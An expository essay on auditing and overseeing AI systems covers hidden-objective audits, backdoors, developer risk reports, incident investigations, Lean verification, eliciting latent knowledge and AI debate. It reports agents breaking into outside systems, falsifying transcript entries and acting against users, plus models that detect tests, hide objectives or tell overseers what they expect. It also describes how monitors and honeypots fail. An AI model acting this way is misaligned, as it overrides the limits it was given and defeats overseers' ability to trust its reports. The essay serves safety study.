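| Inputs and outputs only | Compare the answers to chosen inputs | Whether the system shows a fault on the inputs tried, and how often it is likely to fail on similar ones |
| Weights and activations as well | Calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a fault, retrain a copy, and change activations | Whether a fault turns up under a much more powerful search, and whether an internal signal affects the output |
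| Training data, records and staff | Look for the origin of a behaviour and check how the developer tested for it | Why the behaviour probably arose, and whether the developer would have noticed it |

An auditor with access to a model's weights can run tests that an auditor limited to asking questions can't, such as retraining a copy. Suppose a model fails when asked to find flaws in software, but a copy does well after she trains it on a few worked examples. The examples were too few to teach the skill from nothing, so the original model probably had most of it already. An auditor who could only send questions might have reported that the skill was missing.

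Inspecting a model's weights without finding a fault doesn't prove that it has none. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a fault that no feasible inspection will find, even with access to the weights. An accidental fault may be much easier to find, since nobody designed it to be hidden.

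### An audit with a known answer

Auditors of a real model seldom learn what they missed, so Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a game in which the organisers knew the model's hidden objective. As *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes, they gave the model the objective of exploiting the supposed flaws of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reused this objective in their own auditing test.

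Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective or how the organisers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective.

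The result supports Casper's argument, but it comes from one model and four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from their success alone which mattered more. The data probably helped a great deal, because the organisers had planted the objective partly through invented documents, the kind that AI agents found almost immediately in the later test. If a model acquired an unwanted aim by accident, its training data would contain no such documents, and the evidence might be scattered across millions of ordinary examples.

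The game was also easier than a real audit because the teams had reason to think there was something to find. When an auditor of a real model finds nothing, either the model has no hidden objective or it has one that the auditor missed. The success of three teams in a game does not establish how likely a miss is for a different model. Taylor notes in *Loss of Oversight* that some planted faults are usually much harder to catch, particularly those the model has no introspective awareness of, such as an isolated backdoor.

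Outside auditors usually get less access than the three successful teams. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic let it use the model and read the model's reasoning for ten business days. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mostly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR, which was not paid for the work, wrote the first draft of the published summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

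A developer that selects most of the evidence can mislead an auditor without lying. It may report accurate benchmark scores but never have tested the ability that matters.

### Anthropic's case for low risk

Some developers now publish a structured argument that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, instead of only listing test results. Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. The report concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

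In a series of linked claims, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can conceal, and that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm. The report separates two kinds of severe misalignment that Anthropic might not know about: pervasive misalignment, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations. It calls the first kind very unlikely and the expected harm from the second low. Further claims are about the chance that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one of these problems did exist.

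Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the claim about pervasive misalignment is wrong. It supports the claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests for misalignment.

These four kinds of evidence strengthen each other less if they could all be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a developer has four checks, and each would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. If they all fail in the same cases, such as when a model detects that it is being examined, the chance is still 20%. Tests of the current model and experience with earlier ones could share this weakness. The review of the training process is less exposed because it doesn't rely on the model's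 behaviour.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public one made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

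This reason for agreement will not last long. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, Anthropic will need a new argument for a more capable successor, and METR has already found it hard to say how capable the newest models are. Anthropic would then have to rely more on its safeguards and its tests for misalignment, where METR found the evidence weakest.

METR had some independent grounds for doubting the monitoring. According to its list of publications, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research also found a number of new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

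The October verdict repeated a pattern from the spring, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic based the claim partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release, including the results of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field. The lack of such reports became available as evidence only after people had been using the model for some time.

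### What the reviewers could see and publish

The October review is also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

In November, METR published a much deeper inquiry into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which shared extensive non-public data with METR. The public saw less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

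METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted the evidence behind them, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

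METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. People outside the company can't settle that disagreement from the evidence, because most of it is missing.

Readers could follow the reasoning in the October review, but it was based on little evidence. The November assessment was based on much more, but that evidence couldn't be shown to readers, so they had to trust the assessors. To decide whether the model it rents is safe, the bank likewise has to judge whether METR is competent and independent, and whether it saw enough. METR's practice of disclosing important redactions helps the bank judge whether it saw enough. It would help more if a second group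 could see the same evidence and reach its own conclusion, which is how scientists usually deal with results that depend on judgement.

### How long present methods will work

The UK AI Security Institute's review, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), is more favourable to today's methods. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, as well as a literature review and the team's own analysis. The institute concludes in its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that existing techniques "largely work well for today's AI systems". Taylor's personal view is slightly less positive, that present oversight is pretty decent, neither great nor terrible.

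This can be reconciled with METR's criticism, because methods that catch most of the misbehaviour current models show may still be too weak to justify confidence that they have missed nothing serious. Even a method that has caught every known case of one kind of misbehaviour may not detect another kind, and ruling that out would require a different method.

The study's main concern is that current methods depend on features of AI systems that developers did not design to last. Models often reason in readable text, store their memories as text, and have only a limited ability to tell when they are being tested. The researchers identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken as such features change. For example, a future system might store memories as lists of numbers instead of text. Or it might keep changing its weights between tasks, so that an audit done before release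 would describe a model that no longer exists. This would be a stronger form of Hatherley's update opacity.

Other methods can't yet make up for these limits. A monitor that checks only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, but it works best when harmful actions are obviously harmful. At the bank, it would flag a transfer to an unknown account but couldn't distinguish an unfair refusal from a fair one. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but the more advanced white-box methods aren't yet ready for work that safety broadly depends on. Training models to report their own misconduct is at an early stage.

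The experts disagreed about several things that affect how much any of this matters:

- Some expect models that reason entirely in their activations to replace those that reason in text, which would remove one of the strongest sources of evidence that auditors now have. Others don't.
- They disagree about whether monitoring a model's actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. If it would, developers need less evidence before release that the model itself is well behaved.
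- They disagree about honeypots, staged situations in which a model seems to have a chance to misbehave. A model that resists the temptation may be trustworthy, or it may have recognised the trap.
- It is also unclear whether a model trained to be honest with its overseers will stay honest in real use, or only in situations that resemble its training.

Much of the evidence about misalignment comes from honeypots, which are staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The most relevant question for audits is therefore whether models behave the same way in real situations. More honeypot tests wouldn't settle this, because researchers would need to compare the results with a model's behaviour in real situations of equal temptation, and they can't safely arrange many of those.

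The study's researchers used their own judgement to rate how likely and how serious each problem is, and their ratings cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research. They predict that oversight will weaken if nobody intervenes. They recommend that developers track the features that oversight depends on and report any changes. Developers don't routinely measure many of these features now, so some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

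### Searching the records after an incident

After an incident, an operator can examine the AI agent's transcript, which contains its instructions, its actions and often its reasoning. In principle, investigators can therefore find out much more than they could about a human employee. Two incidents from 2026 show how much work such an investigation takes.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. An outside partner had built the test environments. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. The people running the tests did not know about the connection, and found out only when they reviewed the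 transcripts.

Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked which models and periods the search covered and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of tests with internet access, and it found a fourth incident among them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that this incident dated from January, so the evidence had existed for about seven months before anybody noticed it.

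Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, as it reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

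Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the scan works. If the scan missed half of all incidents, it would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. The four also came from the same partner's tests, so a scan that caught one would probably catch the others.

Sampling the transcripts that the first stage discarded wouldn't rule out missed incidents either. Suppose an auditor read 3,000 of them at random and found no incidents. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the remaining 472 million transcripts, or 472,000, could still contain one.

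The better reason to believe the result is that a model reaching an outside system will nearly always leave an address in its transcript. A search for addresses should therefore find the incident, provided that the transcript is complete and is among those searched. The search would miss misconduct that involved no internet access, so it can't support a wider claim that the models behaved well.

### An outside inquiry at OpenAI

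OpenAI faced a more serious case in July 2026, when agents in one of its security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

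Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods in detail, and this description is as useful as their findings for understanding what such an inquiry can establish. They report that they agreed seven questions with OpenAI, which chose the period they would examine and could redact non-public information from their report.

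OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection helps in working out what happened, but it is a poor basis for judging how typical it was, because it leaves out agents that came close but did nothing wrong. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the agents' main message channel. Each return visit substantially changed the investigators' understanding, and they expanded and revised the report considerably. If the inquiry had ended after two days, the same investigators would have published a less accurate report.

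To test how complete their evidence was, the investigators also picked 100 messages at random from the channel and tried to find the action in the transcripts that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because most of the transcripts had small parts missing, they estimated that their evidence covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel.

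The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. They estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained some entries that the agents had falsified. All the falsified entries they found were small and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but couldn't rule them out. Every search of this kind assumes that the record is independent of the system it describes, and falsified entries undermine that assumption.

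The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read in full. If they averaged only a million tokens each, a person reading at an ordinary speed would need more than thirty working years. The investigators spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI agents that did most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The investigators caught the agents making a number of errors and expect there were others.

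METR had set out in July, before the inquiry, what outsiders would need for a thorough investigation. The access at OpenAI met some of these conditions:

| What METR wanted investigators to have | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and the messages from the main channel |
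| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Not part of the inquiry |

The lack of access to the main model was a serious gap, because that model produced 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the broader set. The investigators could read what it had done, but they couldn't change one detail of the situation and see whether it would have acted differently. The engineer at the bank can do that by changing the postcode on a loan file.

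The inquiry also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in May had already documented 44 incidents at several developers in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

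## Can an answer be checked without understanding the system that gave it?

People use tests and audits to decide whether to trust a system in general, but sometimes they only need to know whether one answer is right. They can often check that without knowing anything about the system, as the loan officer did when she looked up the missed payment in March. Mathematical proofs are the easiest to check, since a fairly small program can verify every step. Refusals, strategies and research plans are much harder to check, because nobody has a dependable way to score them. A second AI system can help, but then someone has to find out whether it is right.

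### Finding and checking

The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Someone who tries dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, finds the first factor, 1,009, on the 169th attempt. But if a system gives the answer 1,009 × 1,013, one multiplication confirms it, whether the system reasoned, guessed or copied. For longer numbers, this kind of search can take enormously more divisions, while the check is still one multiplication.

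In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that someone can check quickly, however hard it was to find, but a "no" may have no such evidence. The officer needed only one line to confirm that the statements contained a missed payment. If the system had answered that there was none, she would have had to read every line to be sure. For the same reason, it is hard to check a report that a program has no security hole or that a contract has no trap.

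### What a good record proves

When nobody can check a single answer, people can still look at how earlier answers turned out. Medicine provides the best argument that this is enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that nobody is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because the drugs worked.

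Understanding how something works can even mislead people about its effects. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. In a large trial, patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. The doctors had a sensible account of the mechanism, but they could learn that the treatment did harm only by counting deaths.

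In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek accept that people can't follow a large computer simulation, so they base trust in it on other evidence, an approach called computational reliabilism. Programmers can check that the code solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements. They can also test whether the results hold when the assumptions change slightly, look at the simulation's past successes and failures, and draw on the judgement of experts in the field.

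Some of this evidence is missing for a trained model. A weather simulation solves known equations, so a programmer can check the code against them. Nobody has equations for who repays a loan, so a bank that uses a model to predict repayment has to rely mostly on the model's record of past predictions.

A record covers only the outcomes someone could score. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and the system approves 600, of whom 570 repay, so the bank sees a repayment rate of 95%. If only 20 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, the system made the right decision in 950 cases. If 300 of them would have repaid, it was right in only 670. The bank's records are the same in both cases.

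Medical researchers avoid this problem by giving a drug to some patients at random, withholding it from others and counting the outcomes in both groups. The bank could likewise lend to 50 refused applicants chosen at random. If 38 of them repaid, it would learn that the system was probably turning away a lot of good customers. But the bank would lose money on some of the loans and have to wait years for the results. A government deciding whether to go to war can't run such an experiment.

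A drug's record also carries over to new patients more safely than a model's record does to new uses. Aspirin stays the same molecule and doesn't act differently because it is in a trial, whereas a developer can update a model overnight, and the model may detect a test and behave differently during it.

These replies limit London's argument to cases where someone measures the results, including the results of saying no. They don't refute it, because he had treatments with measurable results in mind.

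### The best case: computer-checked proof

A mathematical proof can be checked directly, without a record. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a program short enough for experts to read, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A user therefore has to trust the kernel but not the model that wrote the proof. According to Scientific American, certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct.

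Proofs in ordinary prose don't have this advantage. In February 2026, OpenAI published its proof attempts for ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, noting that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Lean can't establish whether the formal theorem expresses what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes this in Lean but carelessly defines a prime as any whole number greater than 1. The proof then takes one line, because every even number *n* above 2 equals 2 + (*n* − 2), and both parts are greater than 1. Lean would accept the proof because it is valid, but it proves a trivial statement instead of Goldbach's conjecture.

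The same question arises with a Lean proof that a newcomer announced on the Lean community's chat forum in July 2025. In *New Member*, Washburn (2025) described 9,250 lines of code as proving that Yang–Mills theory, the theory behind the strong nuclear force, exists and has a "mass gap", which concerns the smallest energy a particle in the theory can have. He had reduced the problem to four constants from his own framework, Recognition Science. He stressed that the code contained no extra axioms and no uses of "sorry", the word that makes Lean accept a step without proof. Those are good signs, but they don't show that his definition of a gauge field is the one physicists use, so anyone who wants to know what the theorem establishes has to read the definitions.

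In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence half of this problem, but not the mass gap. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that the company also announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other famous conjectures. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and the company had a version in Lean the next day, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

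OpenAI asked a group of outside experts to "shepherd" each discovery. According to DoNews, they were to read and verify the proof, explain it clearly, check how it credited earlier work and decide how to release it. Lean does only part of the verification and none of the other tasks.

The Yang–Mills committee had five members, including Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the prize problem. In early November it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes the answer the committee had reached by 25 November. According to the paper, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

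The formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The experts also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, an omission that proof checkers don't test for.

The committee needed weeks for this, but checking the whole argument by hand would have been far more work. The effort of judging a proof's statement depends mainly on how many definitions people have to compare with the usual ones, and hardly at all on the number of steps in the proof. The statement of local smoothing was probably easier to judge, because it uses standard objects that analysts have worked with for decades.

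Judging statements could still become a bottleneck if models produce theorems faster than experts can read them. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through them four days later in *On mass-produced math*. About 42% had a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

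Announcements can also overstate what a theorem proves. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes how the published version of another result, about the equations of fluid flow, made a narrower claim than the announcement had.

An expert can have good grounds to believe a proof before he understands it. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem in quantum computing in 2016, and is one of the people best placed to understand OpenAI's new proof of the full theorem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the proof is correct because of the reported Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it. He found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning interesting but opaque.

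Checking a certificate shows that a theorem is true, but not what else its proof is good for. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI models, though he would rather they didn't.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, suggested that OpenAI's system might owe its results to clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers can be verified, and might not generalize beyond that field. He was writing about what the system can do, but the point applies at least as well to people's ability to check its answers.

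### Answers without a checker

Suppose the bank asks its system whether to keep lending to seasonal businesses, and the system recommends that it stop. Three years later, the bank's losses have fallen. Perhaps the advice was good, or perhaps the economy improved and the bank would have earned more by continuing to lend to them. It can't rerun those three years to find out. A government that follows a model's advice on pensions may wait thirty years for the result and still be unable to separate the effect of the advice from that of everything else that happened.

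Anthropic used this difference to decide which tasks AI agents could safely do in one research project. It gave them tasks where an objective benchmark shows whether a fix works, and contrasted these with tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement can let an agent's errors pass.

Research plans lie somewhere in between, because someone can eventually carry out a plan but usually has to choose it first. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could make such choices in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other and was strongly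 confident after the discussion. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared the same preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion, and found 77% agreement.

The 60% is weak evidence of any ability. If all 19 models in the comparison had been guessing independently, the best of them would have reached 60% about half the time. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests that it was doing more than guessing, but with 92 pairs the improvement could partly be luck. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models had scored near chance and one below it.

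Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The study's findings about the experts may matter more. Before discussion, their preferences between proposals agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement afterwards was 49%. It rose to 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion. The 77% comes from an even more select group with large differences in score. So for most pairs of proposals, the experts gave no verdict firm enough to check a model against.

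The experts may have needed more time. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The reader objected that neither the experts nor the models, which couldn't search the web, had enough basis for a considered opinion. Even if a model agreed perfectly with the experts, that would not show that the research they preferred would have worked.

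One way around this is to compare an AI's proposals with what researchers go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what the same fields published in 2026. The models often picked the right tasks and general methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. By this measure, a brilliant idea that researchers had missed would count as a failure. But when experts compared AI proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which, they gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

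The same reviewers found that the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest short of them in expected success. This is a problem for anyone who must judge an AI system's plans by reading them, because good presentation is the easiest quality to see.

Carrying out a plan gives better evidence, and *rTaste* (2026) notes that opinions of research ideas can change once someone has tried them. In its experiments, agents proposed inexpensive tests based on a new paper, predicted the outcomes and chose among their own proposals. The agents were worse at judging their proposals than at coming up with them. If that is typical, people can't simply let the system that wrote the plans choose among them.

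### A diamond in a vault

Human judgement would fail as a check in a more troubling way if a system had information that would show its overseers they were wrong, but had learned in training to tell them what they already believed. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

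"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that contains a diamond. An AI system operates complicated defences against thieves, and the owners watch the vault through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what will happen and what the camera will show. The owners want to train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

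They train the reporter on situations in which they think they know the answer, and reward it when its answer matches theirs. Two different kinds of reporter could do well at this. A "direct translator" looks up in the predictor's state what has happened to the diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer the owners reward |
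|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thief gets in | the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | an empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a picture in front of the camera | the diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the training set has 1,000 situations and ten of them belong in the bottom row. The direct translator earns a reward 990 times and the human simulator 1,000 times. Training therefore favours the human simulator, even though it is wrong in the ten cases where the owners most need help.

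The owners could try to remove every case in which a thief might have fooled them. Both reporters would then score 1,000 out of 1,000, so the rewards would not favor either. Which one training produced would depend on something else, such as which was easier for the network to learn. Simulating a person might well be easier if the predictor represents the world in terms very unlike a person's.

More cameras and cleverer judges would leave fewer cases in the bottom row. But the reporter could learn to simulate those judges too, and it would still be wrong whenever a thief fooled them.

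Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another possible fix, in which the owners reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's state. A human simulator's answers vary less with that state, because it gives the same answer whether the diamond or a picture of it is in front of the camera. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the camera image, then answer as if the chosen story were true. Its answers would vary with the state without telling the owners anything about the diamond.

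The vault is artificial, but the same training problem could arise for any system that learns from people's judgements. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical language model that always gives the answer a person is most likely to believe. When asked whether it is now completely honest, it answers yes. Suppose officers at the bank label thousands of statements as genuine or forged, and a few forgeries are good enough to fool them. Training on these labels rewards the model for calling those forgeries genuine, even if its activations distinguish them from real statements.

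Christiano and colleagues deliberately looked for the worst case, and did not show that ordinary training produces human simulators. Some experiments are more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the models' activations could usually still recover the right answer, even on questions harder than those used to train the probes. But the researchers could score the probes only because they knew the right answers. The bank could likewise test a probe on forgeries it had made itself, but it couldn't check whether the probe worked as well on forgeries that had fooled everyone.

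### Using AI to check AI

If people can't judge an answer on their own, another AI system may be able to help. In *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) proposed training two systems to argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. They hoped lying in such a debate would be harder than exposing a lie.

Debate could help most when the answer is "there is nothing wrong here". The officer could have one system defend the claim that the shopkeeper's statements show no missed payment, and reward another for finding one, instead of reading every line herself. If the second system points to a line, she checks that line. If it finds nothing, she has some reason to accept the claim, provided the second system is as capable as the first and really was trying.

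Irving and colleagues made the advantage precise. In theory, a judge who watches a debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger than NP, the class of problems a judge can settle by quickly checking a single piece of evidence. Real debaters aren't perfect players, and most of the bank's questions aren't well-defined mathematical problems, so the theorem gives a reason to try debate but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

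In experiments, debate has worked best when the debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories the judges could not read. The models could quote from the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate had mixed results on tasks where the judge lacked skill rather than access to a text.

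A quotation gives the judge something solid to check, but many arguments don't. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater could build a long argument out of plausible steps, one of which is false, without either debater being able to say which. The honest debater can insist that there is an error somewhere, but the judge has often heard the same complaint about sound arguments. Training debaters to win might also make them better at convincing the judge of false claims.

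In July 2026, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, pursued another approach, which is to train AI assistants to help people oversee other systems. Trainers can reward such an assistant for finding faults they planted, which lets them score it fairly, but only on faults they could think of. If they instead reward it for reports that people find helpful, they are again training on human judgements, and the assistant could itself become a human simulator.

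Any such checker faces the further problem that the system it oversees may be much more capable than it is. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this matters in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other, and rated them with Elo scores, which come from chess. If one player's score is higher by *d*, the standard formula for the weaker player's chance of winning is:

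*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

This chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 1/11, or about 9%, when the gap is 400 points. The chance of successful oversight also depends on the game, because some games make the overseer's job easier than the other side's. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors hidden in code and 9.4% in a wargame. The estimated rates were even lower for larger gaps.

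These figures come from simple games, so they aren't estimates of the chance of successfully overseeing a real system. The difference between the games is more informative than any single figure. A well-chosen form of oversight can make up for some of the gap in ability, but none of the forms tested here made up for all of it.

### Who checks the checker?

If the bank uses a second system to check the first, it seems to need a third to check the second, and so on. The outside investigators at OpenAI faced a similar problem when they relied on one of the models involved in the incident to read the transcripts.

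Engels and colleagues studied one response, a chain of checkers. A trusted checker tests a slightly more capable system, and if that system passes, it becomes the checker for the next one. The success rates above already assume such a chain. Smaller steps make each check easier but add more places for something to go wrong. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently, the chain succeeds about 77% of the time. One deceptive system that gets through might make later failures more likely, because it could approve others like itself.

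A developer could instead use an older, weaker model as the checker because it is less likely to be capable of a hidden plan, but it may also be less able to spot one. Checkers from several developers would help if they made different mistakes, but models trained on much the same text and similar human ratings may miss the same things.

Lean offers a better answer because its chain of checkers is very short. An AI system can write the proof, translate it into Lean and repair its own mistakes without being trusted at any step, because Lean's kernel checks the proof and people check that the theorem says what they meant. The chain can end there because the kernel is a program that experts can read.

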